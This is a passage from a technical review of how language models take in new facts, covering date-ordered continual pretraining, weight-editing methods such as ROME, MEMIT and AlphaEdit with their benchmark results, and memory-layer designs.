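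The Wikipedia results suggest that the large losses on general pages overstate the loss of facts. Models trained without replay lost little on Wikipedia, where the researchers scored only proper nouns, which excludes most changes of format and phrasing. These models often scored highest on a given month's Wikipedia years after training on that month's crawl. New crawls repeat a lot of old material. Cheng and colleagues found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama, an open collection of training text, were versions from before 2023, even though the collection also included a direct copy of a newer Wikipedia.

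In one pair of runs with half replay, Li and colleagues also tried removing some of these repeats by deleting text from each new month that had appeared earlier in the same ten-month window. The gap on unchanged Wikipedia passages shrank slightly, from 0.017 to 0.014, but on older NumPy documentation it grew from 0.029 to 0.085. They suspect that code is so rare on the web that the deletions removed too much of it.

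### General ability after 113 updates

Li and colleagues measured general ability with CORE, an average over 22 tasks of world knowledge and language understanding. The model scored 48.5 after its initial training on the 2013 dump. After 113 updates on new pages only, it scored 48.5 in the shorter chain and 49.6 in the longer one. With half replay, the longer chain scored 50.1. Training on all 113 later dumps at once, from the same starting point, gave 49.9, and the model retrained from scratch in July 2024 scored 50.6. Repeated runs differed by about 0.3.

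Eleven years of new web text moved the general average by less than two points in either direction. This is probably the best evidence that a long rolling refresh can leave general ability roughly unchanged, but it comes from an average, and from small models that had little of that ability. The mathematics answers come closer to testing a skill, and on those the chain without replay fell clearly behind the retrained model. Even so, that test measured how well the models predicted the text of an answer, not whether they could solve the problem. The models were also tested on factual questions with answers to fill in, but they did so poorly that the trends were mostly noise.

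### Training in date order

In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) made the whole of pretraining into a chain. They trained a model with 6 billion weights on Common Crawl dumps in order, from 2018 to 2025, and compared it with a model of the same design trained on dumps in shuffled order. Each model trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. The date-ordered model got about 315 billion tokens from each year of data, a hundred times as much as from each month in TiC-LM's longer chain.

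Fabre and colleagues also scheduled the learning rate differently, keeping it high along the main line of training. At the end of each year they split off a copy and lowered its rate over 30,000 steps to produce that year's finished model. They then continued training from the main line rather than from the finished copy, so they never had to raise the rate again. A company could do the same, but it would have to keep the unfinished weights and repeat post-training for every release.

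The researchers built KairosQA to test knowledge, using 7,167 pairs of a subject and a relation whose answer changes over time. One question asks who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in a given year. The answer is James Borrego for 2019 and Charles Lee for 2024. Most of the wrong options are correct answers for neighbouring years, so a model has to connect the fact with its date. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

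The final date-ordered model scored 38.6% on questions about 2024 and 32.4% on questions about 2020. The shuffled model did best on 2015 and 2020 but scored close to chance on 2024, although its training text included that year. Fabre and colleagues attribute the drop to older facts appearing in dump after dump and crowding out newer ones. Public models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 show the same decline towards recent years.

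The two models differed in data as well as order. The shuffled one trained on dumps from 2020 to 2024, so it missed the pages from 2025 about 2024. But every yearly copy of the date-ordered model did best on the year just before its training ended, which is hard to explain without the order. The gain was also uneven across subjects. When the model had to write out its answer, it did more than twice as well on the most popular tenth of subjects as on the less popular half.

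The two models ended training with about the same score on OLMES, a standard set of tests of language understanding and general knowledge. The shuffled model scored higher for the first half of training, and the date-ordered model caught up in the final third.

Two models trained on similar amounts of similar text reached the same general score but gave answers from different years, so the date of a model's facts is not tied to its general ability. An added year of text may still improve skill as well as update facts, since the date-ordered model's general score kept rising from one year to the next, as expected of a model still in pretraining.

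Fabre and colleagues also tested the effect of the text's age separately from its amount. They took the main line as it stood at the end of 2021 and lowered the learning rate while training on pages from 2024 instead of 2021. The OLMES score was 73.2% with the 2024 pages and 71.7% with the 2021 pages. Both runs were equally long, so the newer pages must have made the difference, unless 1.5 points from a single pair of runs is just noise. The researchers think the newer dumps are of better quality.

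*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that three large web collections shift over the years in vocabulary, syntax and topic. The biggest change came in 2017, when Common Crawl began to add addresses near the million most popular domains, and the number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. A developer who replaces last year's crawl with this year's therefore changes the kind of text the model learns from, as well as the facts in it.

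Keeping old and new facts together proved difficult. Fabre and colleagues lowered the learning rate while training the 2025 model on an even mix of new pages and educational pages from 2020. The model then answered slightly more of the older multiple-choice questions but fewer about 2021 to 2025, and changing the mix only changed which period lost accuracy. Half replay looked much better in TiC-LM, probably because most words on a web page do not depend on the year, whereas in KairosQA the answers from different years compete directly. Averaging the weights of the yearly copies also failed, as an equal average of all of them scored below the 2025 model on every year, including 2018. This result does not support the idea that each year's facts are stored in a separate part of the weights and can be combined with the others.

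### How one update affects the cost of the next

Training order also affects how easily a model can take in later corrections. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) invented biographies of at least 25,000 people, whose birthdays stay fixed and whose employers change about ten times between 2000 and 2024. They trained small models, with 110 to 682 million weights, on the same records either in date order or shuffled. Then they trained a LoRA on one new fact at a time and counted the steps until the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

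The date-ordered models needed 27% to 58% fewer steps. In the largest model, trained on records without dates, the median correction took 49 steps, compared with 118 after shuffled training. Zhao and Zhu derive a formula for the number of steps:

N ≈ D / (η · A · ‖g₀‖₁)

D is the gap between the log-probabilities of the old and new answers before the correction, η is the learning rate, and A is a constant fitted once. The last term, ‖g₀‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the initial gradient, so it measures how strongly the first step pulls on the weights. For the largest model, the gap was 1.10 times as wide after date-ordered training, but the gradient was 2.40 times as large. The formula therefore predicts 46% as many steps (1.10/2.40), and the observed figure was 42%. Across all the models, predicted and observed steps correlated at 0.91.

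The models trained in date order were easier to correct, but they answered questions about earlier years badly. In date order, two successive records of the same person agree 99% of the time, so the model can predict the employer well without using the year. After shuffling, they agree only about 20% of the time, so the model has to learn which employer belongs to which year.

To remedy this, Zhao and Zhu shuffled the records up to 2020 and kept the later ones in order. The resulting model could recall both past and present facts, and its corrections took 16% to 44% fewer steps than those of a fully shuffled model. The same arrangement worked for invented software tools with 25 numbered versions. When a question did not name a version, the partly ordered model gave the latest answer 98% of the time, compared with 26% for the fully shuffled one. Both could still answer questions about the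 old versions.

They also tried it on Google's post-trained model Gemma-2-9B-it. The 140 million training tokens combined dated and undated questions about 5,324 facts from KairosQA with ordinary educational web text as replay. They trained one version on each fact's recent years in order and another on the same records shuffled. With the ordered records, accuracy on current facts rose from 42% to 98%, and on past years from 40% to 99%. These scores measure how well the model remembered questions it had trained on, so they are weak evidence about learning from ordinary news.

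The number of training steps needed for the next correction is the more useful result for a rolling refresh. Overwriting a further fact took 1.3 times as many steps in the original Gemma as after the ordered update, and 1.8 times as many after the shuffled update. The shuffled update therefore left the model needing about 40% more steps per correction than the original. If the same held for whole months of text, a developer who shuffled every refresh would need more and more training to add new facts, and that training would do more to disturb what the model had already learned. This is only a possibility, because Zhao and Zhu did not repeat the Gemma update.

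Gemma's general ability changed little. Its score went from 85.8% to 84.7% on ARC-Easy and from 81.1% to 81.3% on PIQA, and it stayed at 52.8% on HellaSwag. But the model forgot more of the old facts that were not replayed. On KairosQA facts that the update had left out, it lost about a quarter of the answers about past years that it had previously got right, whichever order the records came in, and this loss did not show up in the three benchmark scores.

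### Reasoning, refusals and developers' practice

The long chains of updates provide much less evidence about behaviour than about knowledge. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), TiC-LM measures adaptation to recent data, retention of earlier knowledge, loss on unseen text and general capability. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes another long series, with a model for every year from 1999 to 2024, and tracks language understanding with two benchmarks, GLUE and HellaSwag. Neither TiC-LM nor the date-ordered experiment reports a separate score for multi-step reasoning or for refusing harmful requests. Both used base models, so refusals would have meant little anyway. Zhao and Zhu used Gemma-2-9B-it, which had been through post-training, but they tested its factual knowledge and general ability, not its refusals.

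Companies have disclosed little about their own updates. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as newly trained, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes continual fine-tuning, but neither gives a learning-rate schedule, the share of replayed data, or scores from before and after an update. When a developer announces only a new cutoff date, outsiders cannot tell whether a short update or a full retraining produced it.

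## Editing individual facts in the weights

A developer who trains a model on new web pages can't choose which facts it takes in, whereas knowledge editing targets one chosen fact. If changing the weights can update facts separately from skills, one would expect knowledge editing to do it. The results so far are poor. When researchers applied edits one after another, several standard methods destroyed a model's reasoning within 100 edits. The most stable method left reasoning almost intact, but the edited model could seldom use its new facts to infer others.

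### From a fact to a weight change

The most studied methods treat part of the model as a lookup table. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block that ends by multiplying a vector by a matrix W. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains that any such matrix can act as a memory, in which the input vector is a key and the output vector is the value stored under it.

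A standard test case concerns the French actress Danielle Darrieux. When a model reads "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", the vector that reaches W at the last token of her name is the key, and later layers turn the resulting value into "French". The test edit replaces "French" with "English". Because "English" is false, a model that gives this answer most likely got it from the edit.

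The original method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It first picks a layer by causal tracing, which searches for the hidden state (the model's internal vector for one token at one layer) that most affects the answer. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between where causal tracing locates a fact and where editing it succeeds.

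ROME then records the key k and uses gradient descent to find a new value m that would make the model answer "English" if W produced it. Finally, it solves for a change Δ such that (W + Δ)k = m. This Δ is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, the same form as a rank-1 LoRA update.

MEMIT, from Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022) in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, it also replaces ROME's exact equation with a least-squares compromise. At each layer it looks for the Δ that minimises

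Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the new facts and pulls each key towards its new value. The second covers keys collected from ordinary text and penalises any change in how the layer handles them, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution, here in the notation of *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024):

Δ = (M − WK) Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

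K and M hold the new keys and values as columns, and C summarises the old keys, with λ absorbed into it. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) computed C from 100,000 text samples and took about nine hours to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights.

For example, if the formula is applied to one new fact whose key k has length 1, and C is 0.25 times the identity matrix, the layer's output for k moves 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the way to its target. The output for another key of length 1 whose dot product with k is 0.5 shifts half as much in the same direction, although the edit wasn't meant to change it. The output for a key at right angles to k doesn't change. An edit therefore also affects whatever the model represents in a similar way.

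*AlphaEdit* (2024) replaces the penalty with a constraint. In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) describe it as projecting the weight change onto the null space of the preserved knowledge, the set of directions that the old keys do not use. The new weights are W + ΔP, where the matrix P satisfies Pkⱼ = 0 for every preserved key kⱼ. Then (W + ΔP)kⱼ = Wkⱼ, so the layer's output for the old keys is unchanged. In practice the protection is approximate. A large sample of keys leaves hardly any direction completely unused, so directions that the keys use only slightly, below a set threshold, are treated as free. A fact whose key resembles nothing in the sample has no protection.

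### Four tests of an edit

Researchers judge an edit on four properties. The first three prompts in this table come from standard test data or close variants of it, and the last is an illustration.

| Test | Requirement | Prompt | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The model gives the new answer | The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is | English |
| Generalization | It also does so when the wording changes | Danielle Darrieux's native language is | English |
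| Locality | Answers outside the edit stay the same | The birth year of Danielle Darrieux is | 1917 |
| Portability | The model draws the consequences | Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue belongs to which branch of the Indo-European languages? | Germanic (before: Romance) |

Reliability alone is easy to achieve. Meng, Bau and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J on the new facts reached 100% reliability, but the model then got nearly 90% of answers about neighbouring facts wrong.

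Portability covers ripple effects, the other facts that change when one fact does. It includes multi-hop questions, which combine the edited fact with another one, other names for the subject, and relations asked in reverse. Editing a fact doesn't automatically edit its reverse. Meng, Sharma and colleagues note that MEMIT needs separate edits for "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook".

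Early success rates of nearly 100% came from lenient tests. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song et al., 2025) reviewed the evaluations of twelve editing methods. Only two of the evaluations measured portability, and only one let the model write its own answer. The rest used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks each prediction. A model that gets the first word wrong can still score well on the later ones.

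### From one edit to a thousand

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) compared eleven methods more strictly in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They used six models with 7 to 14 billion weights, but did not test every method on every model. They took single facts from two datasets, ZsRE and WikiData-counterfact, and events from a third, ELKEN. The models wrote their own answers, and another language model judged whether the meaning was right. Its judgments matched those of human judges in 96% of 250 sampled cases.

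The next table gives reliability for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ZsRE when edits arrive one at a time. MEND trains a second network to predict the weight change for each fact.

| Method | 1 edit | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 84% | 80% | 74% | 69% |
| MEMIT | 79% | 74% | 73% | 75% | 73% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
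| ROME | 80% | 73% | 43% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| MEND | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the table reflect more than forgotten edits. Ren and colleagues also gave edited models the relevant facts as text with each question. With this help, the model answered 84% of the questions correctly after ten ROME edits but none after 100, so it could no longer copy an answer from its prompt. MEMIT's breaking point is less certain than the table suggests, because the model in this second experiment had already scored zero after 500 edits.

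Earlier work had found a slower decline before the breakdown. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time and found that the model's answers about neighbouring facts got steadily worse, though it lost only about a third as many previous edits as it did with ROME.

The problem persisted in larger models. On Qwen3-14B, ROME's reliability was 68% for single edits and 0.1% after the full sequence. AlphaEdit's reliability also depends heavily on the model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it reached up to 51% for single edits but was zero after the full sequence at both settings that Ren and colleagues tried. Liu, Song and colleagues, however, report 94% after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on Llama-2-7B. Differences in set-up or scoring may explain the gap, but the two results are hard to reconcile.

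Events were harder still, partly because the editors need triplets, so Ren and colleagues first had a language model break each event into separate facts. In one example from their instructions, Paul Wight founds NexGen Technologies in Bergen and appoints Martin Allen as its CEO. The sample answer keeps the founding and the appointment but drops Bergen. Padmanabhan and colleagues raised this difficulty with turning news into triplets.

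### What happened to other answers and to reasoning

After the full ZsRE sequence, AlphaEdit's locality score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 8.4%, compared with 14.3% for the unedited model. Locality should measure whether answers stay the same, so an unedited model should score 100% by definition. The grader evidently compared the answers with the dataset's reference answers instead, and the original model gets most of those wrong. On this measure, AlphaEdit lost about two-fifths of the correct answers. It did far worse on WikiData-counterfact, where the score fell from 30.2% to 1.3%.

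Ren and colleagues also checked whether answers to questions the edits didn't target stayed identical word for word. After a single AlphaEdit edit, 21% did, and after the full sequence of edits, only 1% did. This check is too strict, because it counts harmless changes of wording as failures. Still, it shows that the edits changed the model's output far beyond their targets.

Portability was also low. After the full ZsRE sequence, the AlphaEdit model answered 8.6% of the portability questions correctly, compared with 3.7% before any edit. With Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), a simple method that retrieves the new facts from a store, the same model answered 46% correctly. It therefore had the skill to draw many of these inferences, but the edited weights did not supply the facts in a form it could use.

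SCR also scored higher than every weight-editing method on reliability, at 84%, and its locality score was slightly above that of the unedited model. It took 1.75 seconds to answer, about twice AlphaEdit's 0.83, but did not need the 14 seconds that AlphaEdit spent on each edit. The test suits retrieval because the store held little besides the facts that the questions were about. SCR still had side effects, as only 46% of the answers to outside questions stayed word-for-word the same after the full sequence.

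The most important result on skills comes from Ren and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step before it answers. They used five mathematics benchmarks, ranging from competition problems to olympiad questions, and three broader ones: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro. RECT is a variant of ROME that limits how much the weights can change.

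| Method | Mathematics, 10 edits | Mathematics, 100 edits | Broader tests, 10 edits | Broader tests, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 53.9% | 53.1% | 53.1% | 52.9% |
| ROME | 50.7% | 0.0% | 49.1% | 0.0% |
| RECT | 45.1% | 0.0% | 50.4% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Guessing would get about a quarter of the ARC-Challenge questions right, so a score of zero means the model no longer produced a usable answer. ROME changes only a single matrix, so the number and position of the changed weights are a poor guide to how far the effects reach.

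RECT's score of 33.02% on the AMC competition after ten edits is doubtful. It is identical to RECT's score on another competition, AIME 2024, and may be a copying error. Without AMC, RECT lost only about 1.5 points on average after ten edits. The table does not show how MEMIT affects reasoning, because Ren and colleagues did not include it in this test, and all the results come from one model.

AlphaEdit's small losses may be noise. Its largest was on GPQA-Diamond, where accuracy fell from 28.8% to 24.8% after 100 edits, but random guessing scores 25% there, so the model had little ability to lose. Intact reasoning can also work against an edit. After an edit that made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure in Greek myth, the reasoning model's output began with "Dagobert?", then rejected that answer and ended with Clovis I. The edit had changed the first word, but the reasoning that followed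 overrode it with older associations, which were also wrong in this case.

### Why a small edit might spread

Ren and colleagues explain the damage through the geometry of hidden states. Take the hidden states for n text samples at one layer, each a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The points spread widely along some directions and hardly at all along others. The spread along a direction is given by its singular value σ, and the typical size of a hidden state along it is σ/√n. If an edit shifts the hidden state by c along that direction, the relative change is

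R = √n · |c| / σ

An R of 0.01 means the shift is 1% of the normal signal, and an R above 1 means the shift is larger than the signal.

With 100,000 samples at layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest direction had a σ of 4,922 and the weakest 0.0000385, a ratio of about 128 million. A shift of 0.1 gives an R of 0.006 along the strongest direction and about 820,000 along the weakest. The ratio was at least 4 million in all seven layers that Ren and colleagues list for this model. They argue that even a small edit overwhelms the weak directions and that later layers pass the distortion on. In the worst case, T edits all push the same way and R grows T-fold. Pushes in random directions would partly cancel, and R would grow only with the square root of T.

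The argument assumes that the hidden states are this lopsided, that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions stay fixed as edits accumulate. Measurements by Ren and colleagues support the first assumption. The second holds less well in T5-3B, a model of an older design. The third fails quickly for the weak directions, which they say probably makes the real damage worse than the theory predicts. They call the account a falsifiable hypothesis.

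There are good reasons to doubt that R explains the damage. After one edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, R was above 1 in at least 99.9% of directions in most layers, but a model with one such edit still works. After 100 edits, the model edited with ROME had collapsed, while the one edited with AlphaEdit reasoned almost as well as before. The weak directions may also carry little that the model uses, and Ren and colleagues say they don't assume otherwise.

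The measurements also look odd. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average shift was 9.00 for all three methods, with the same standard deviation and maximum. At layer 31, it was 0.05 for AlphaEdit, 0.03 for MEMIT and 0.53 for ROME. Three different algorithms are unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so much of the shift at layer 30 may come from something common to the runs rather than from the edits.

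Over a sequence of edits, larger values of R went with lower reliability for MEMIT (rank correlation −0.96) and ROME (−0.86). For AlphaEdit, the correlation with reliability was indistinguishable from zero (−0.20), and the correlation with generalization was positive but just short of significance (0.64). Each correlation is based on only a handful of points. R and the damage both grow with the number of edits, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other.

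The stability of the strongest directions in the hidden states tracks behaviour better. Ren and colleagues compared the ten strongest directions at layer 30 before and after editing, using a score where 1 is perfect alignment. With ROME, alignment was 0.97 after ten edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50, while reliability fell from 73% to 43% and then 2%. With AlphaEdit, alignment was still 0.97 after 1,000 edits. This supports the broader idea that editing breaks a model by disturbing the geometry of its hidden states, even if the damage does not start in the weakest directions.

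### Ten thousand edits without changing the weights

Liu, Song and colleagues' method, Latent Knowledge Scalpel, made 10,000 edits at once and kept nearly all of the models' general abilities. It does this by leaving the original weights unchanged. A program checks each prompt for names on a list of edited subjects, allowing for small differences in spelling. If it finds one, a small added network generates a new hidden state for that name, which replaces the original at one middle layer. Otherwise, the unmodified model answers. For Llama-2-7B, the added network takes up 64 megabytes, however many edits it holds.

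| Method, after 10,000 edits to Llama-2-7B | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Knowledge Scalpel | 97.9% | 93.8% | 73.7% |
| MEMIT | 38.1% | 32.0% | 17.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 12.1% | 9.4% | 2.0% |

Liu, Song and colleagues measured general ability with school mathematics problems, sentiment classification and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Such questions rarely name an edited subject, so the added network usually stays off and the model's output is unchanged. The intact scores therefore result from the design and do not show whether 10,000 edits could be made to the original weights without damage. In that respect the method is closer to retrieval, or to memory layers that store new facts separately from the rest of the model, than to ROME.

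Side effects appear when a question names an edited subject. In the locality test, which covered other facts about the same subjects, about a quarter of the answers changed on Llama-2-7B and half on Mistral-7B. For example, before one edit, a model described Barbara Legrand as an actress who did not play football. After an edit that specified only her position, defender, it wrote that she played for Lyon and the French national team and had won several league titles. Liu, Song and colleagues did not test portability.

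### Whether the edited model has learned a fact

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that editing methods learn shortcuts. They argue that an edit meant to change Danielle Darrieux's mother language to English can succeed by linking "Darrieux" to "English", whether or not the words in between matter. They tested this by making 2,000 edits per dataset with nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and then negating the prompts. After AlphaEdit was applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model gave the new answer to 95.6% of the normal prompts from the Multi-Counterfact dataset and 73.1% of the negated ones, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". When they instead edited in the negated statement, that her language is *not* English, and asked the normal question, the model still gave the edit's target answer, "English" in this example,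 83.0% of the time.

The paper's claim that every method collapsed on every dataset is overstated. On Wiki-Counterfact, one of the four datasets, no method produced the new answer for more than 8.2% of the negated prompts on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The main results also lack a score for the unedited model. An unedited model that stores the fact that Darrieux spoke French could correctly continue "is not" with "English", so some of these supposed errors may have been there before the edit.

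In their second test, which avoids that problem, they asked edited models to judge whether the new statement was true or false. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's success on Multi-Counterfact was 86.0% when the model produced the new answer and 31.2% when it judged the statement. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model mostly rejected statements that it would itself complete. Together with the low portability scores, this suggests that many edits associate a new word with a name without changing what the model otherwise treats as true.

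### How many edits a model can take, and whether any adds a skill

The number of times the weights are changed seems to matter more than the number of facts edited. Liu, Xu and colleagues applied their 2,000 edits in 20 batches of 100 and added the earlier edits to the knowledge that each new batch had to preserve. MEMIT then succeeded on 95.5% of ZsRE prompts, whereas in Ren and colleagues' test, which made edits one at a time, it had collapsed by 1,000 edits. The models and scoring differed slightly, but hardly enough to explain the gap. A developer would probably do less damage by collecting a month of corrections and applying them together than by applying each one as it came in.

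Edits made in batches still damage skills. Liu, Song and colleagues found that with thousands of edits, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit substantially reduced scores in mathematics, sentiment classification and inference. The safe number of edits depends on the method. When edits were made one at a time, MEND had destroyed reasoning by the tenth edit, and ROME and RECT destroyed it between the tenth and the hundredth. AlphaEdit preserved reasoning through 100 edits on one model but not through thousands on two others. None of these studies measured MEMIT's effect on reasoning between one edit and a few hundred, the range a developer would need for occasional corrections.

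None of these experiments shows an edit adding a skill. The reasoning model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 83.2% to 85.2% after ten AlphaEdit edits but was 81.4% after 100, so the rise was probably noise. *CaseEdit* (2025) comes closest, using null-space edits to improve what it calls localized commonsense reasoning in small models. That would count as a new skill only if the improvement extended to kinds of questions the edits did not cover.

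The method makes such a gain unlikely, because an edit sets the output for a listed key, while a skill has to work on inputs that nobody listed. But most of these studies looked for damage, and a few benchmark averages could miss a narrow gain. The studies also did not test whether editing a fact made a model less honest or more harmful, which is a separate risk.

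## Storing new facts apart from the rest of the model

Liu, Song and colleagues made 10,000 edits with little damage by leaving a model's weights alone and putting the new answers in an added network. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 go further and keep facts in a separate store, such as a pool of memory slots, a lookup table or an outside database, that is built into the model or attached to it. A developer could then update the store and freeze the rest of the model. In tests so far, models lost much less of their earlier knowledge from updates to memory slots than from ordinary training. But a slot can hold part of a procedure as easily as part of a fact, and the researchers who proposed updating slots hope to use the method for skills too.

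### Whether ordinary models already keep facts and reasoning apart

If an ordinary model kept facts in one set of weights and reasoning in another, a developer could update the first set without a special design. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, found signs of a partial division by layer. They gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions in two modes. In fast mode the model had to answer with a single letter, and in slow mode it wrote out its reasoning first. They counted accuracy in fast mode as knowledge, and the change in accuracy from fast to slow mode as reasoning. On average, reasoning raised accuracy by 19.0 percentage points in mathematics and lowered it by 3.0 in political science.

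Yang and colleagues also compared each layer's hidden states in the two modes for two of the models, Qwen 7B and Llama 8B. The states stayed similar through the lower layers and diverged in the higher ones. The researchers conclude that the lower layers retrieve knowledge, which both modes need, and that the higher layers do the reasoning.

But a simpler explanation is that the higher layers are nearest the output, and the two modes call for different output, so those layers would probably diverge anyway. The definition of knowledge is also loose, because a right answer in fast mode counts as retrieved knowledge even if the model worked it out in a single pass. One sample question, for example, is how many ways 10 professors can divide 20 courses among themselves.

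Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, show how easily such measurements can mislead. They scored 16 models on 24 benchmarks, sorted into mainly factual and mainly reasoning tasks, and examined the internal states of a few of the models. One measure, the share of near-zero entries in the hidden states of the lower layers, varied between benchmarks but did not differ significantly between the factual and the reasoning ones (p = 0.19). When the researchers added the closing word "Answer:" to every prompt, the ranking of the benchmarks changed so much that its correlation with the original was only 0.37.

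Another measure did separate the two kinds of task. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from the model's hidden state before it began to answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier's accuracy beat the baseline by up to 0.22 and 0.69 on two factual benchmarks, and by 0.18 and 0.11 on a logic benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. With two other models, it barely beat the baseline on logic and mathematics. The factual answers became readable in the middle and late layers, which fits poorly with the idea that models look up facts in the early layers and reason in the later ones. Wang and colleagues describe these patterns as associations and do not claim that facts and reasoning have separate locations.

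A model may not store a fact in a single place. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tracked 230 facts, such as the capital of France, across 105 training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice and true/false statements. If the model drew on one shared copy of a fact, once it could give the fact in one format, it should have been able to give it in every other format it had mastered. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, it failed to do so by the expected point.

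Some of these failures probably reflect facts the model had only partly learned. Picking Paris from a list takes less knowledge than producing the name, and facts that first appeared in multiple-choice or true/false formats were the least likely to carry over to other formats.

In the second, more direct experiment, the researchers searched for a small set of components for each fact and format whose removal would impair only that combination. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a set cut accuracy on its target by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Because the search favored sets that had little effect on other formats, it can show that format-specific components exist but not that the formats share no components.

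Step-by-step reasoning appears to draw on several of these sets. On a test of which country a landmark is in, Elhelo and colleagues removed the parts tied to the tested format. Gemma-2-9B then lost 20% to 72% of its accuracy when it answered directly, but only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the parts tied to a *different* format hurt the reasoning model more. An update that changes a fact for one kind of question may therefore leave the model able to recall the old answer in another way. Something like this may have happened when a reasoning model overrode the edit about the father of Eteocles.

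Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Digital Metabolism*, tried to pull facts and reasoning apart by training. They made a model with half a billion weights forget which countries 15 cities are in, while rewarding it for answering correctly when the prompt supplied the information. Recall without help fell from 100% to zero, and the model still answered every question when it had the text. Their case that other abilities should survive rests on the directions in which different tasks pull the weights. To a first approximation, a training step of size η on the factual loss changes the loss on another task by an amount of size

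η · ‖g_fact‖ · ‖g_task‖ · |cos θ|

where g_fact and g_task are the gradients of the two losses and θ is the angle between them. At right angles the cosine is zero, and the second task is unaffected. The researchers measured a cosine of 0.11 between recalling a fact and reading it from a supplied text. Each step therefore disturbed reading about a ninth as much as a step of the same length aimed straight at it, and over thousands of steps even that could add up. They did not measure the angle between factual recall and mathematics, and they say that the link to reasoning in general is unproven.

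### How a memory layer works

An ordinary model has no clearly separate place for facts, so some researchers add one. They replace a feed-forward block, in which every weight acts on every token, with a memory layer. This layer holds a large pool of slots, each with a key and a value, which are lists of numbers that the model learns in training.

For each token, the layer turns the hidden state into a query q and compares it with the keys. It keeps only the few slots whose keys match best, converts their match scores into proportions that add up to 1, and sums their values in those proportions:

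y = Σᵢ sᵢvᵢ, with sᵢ = exp(kᵢ·q) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·q)

Both sums include only the selected slots. If the layer kept two slots with match scores of 2 and 1, the first would supply 73% of the output and the second 27%. A final gate, which also depends on the hidden state, adjusts the result before it goes to the next layer.

Comparing every query with a million keys would be slow, so the layer splits the query in two and matches each half against its own list of about 1,000 half-keys. Each pair of half-keys, one from each list, stands for one slot, so 2,000 comparisons are enough to search a million slots.

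The lookup in a memory layer resembles the one that ROME and MEMIT assume inside an ordinary feed-forward block. But each token reads only a few of the memory layer's slots, and changing a slot directly affects only the tokens that read it.

### Training only the slots that belong to the new text

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) built a model with 1.3 billion weights and put a pool of 1 million memory slots in its middle layer. The model reads at most 128 slots for each token. It reads many more across a batch of text, and training all of those slots still made it forget a lot. Some slots help with general tasks such as syntax, and the model uses them for almost any text.

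The researchers therefore score each slot by how specific it is to the new text:

score(i) = c(i)/Σⱼ c(j) × log[(|B| + 1)/(b(i) + 1)]

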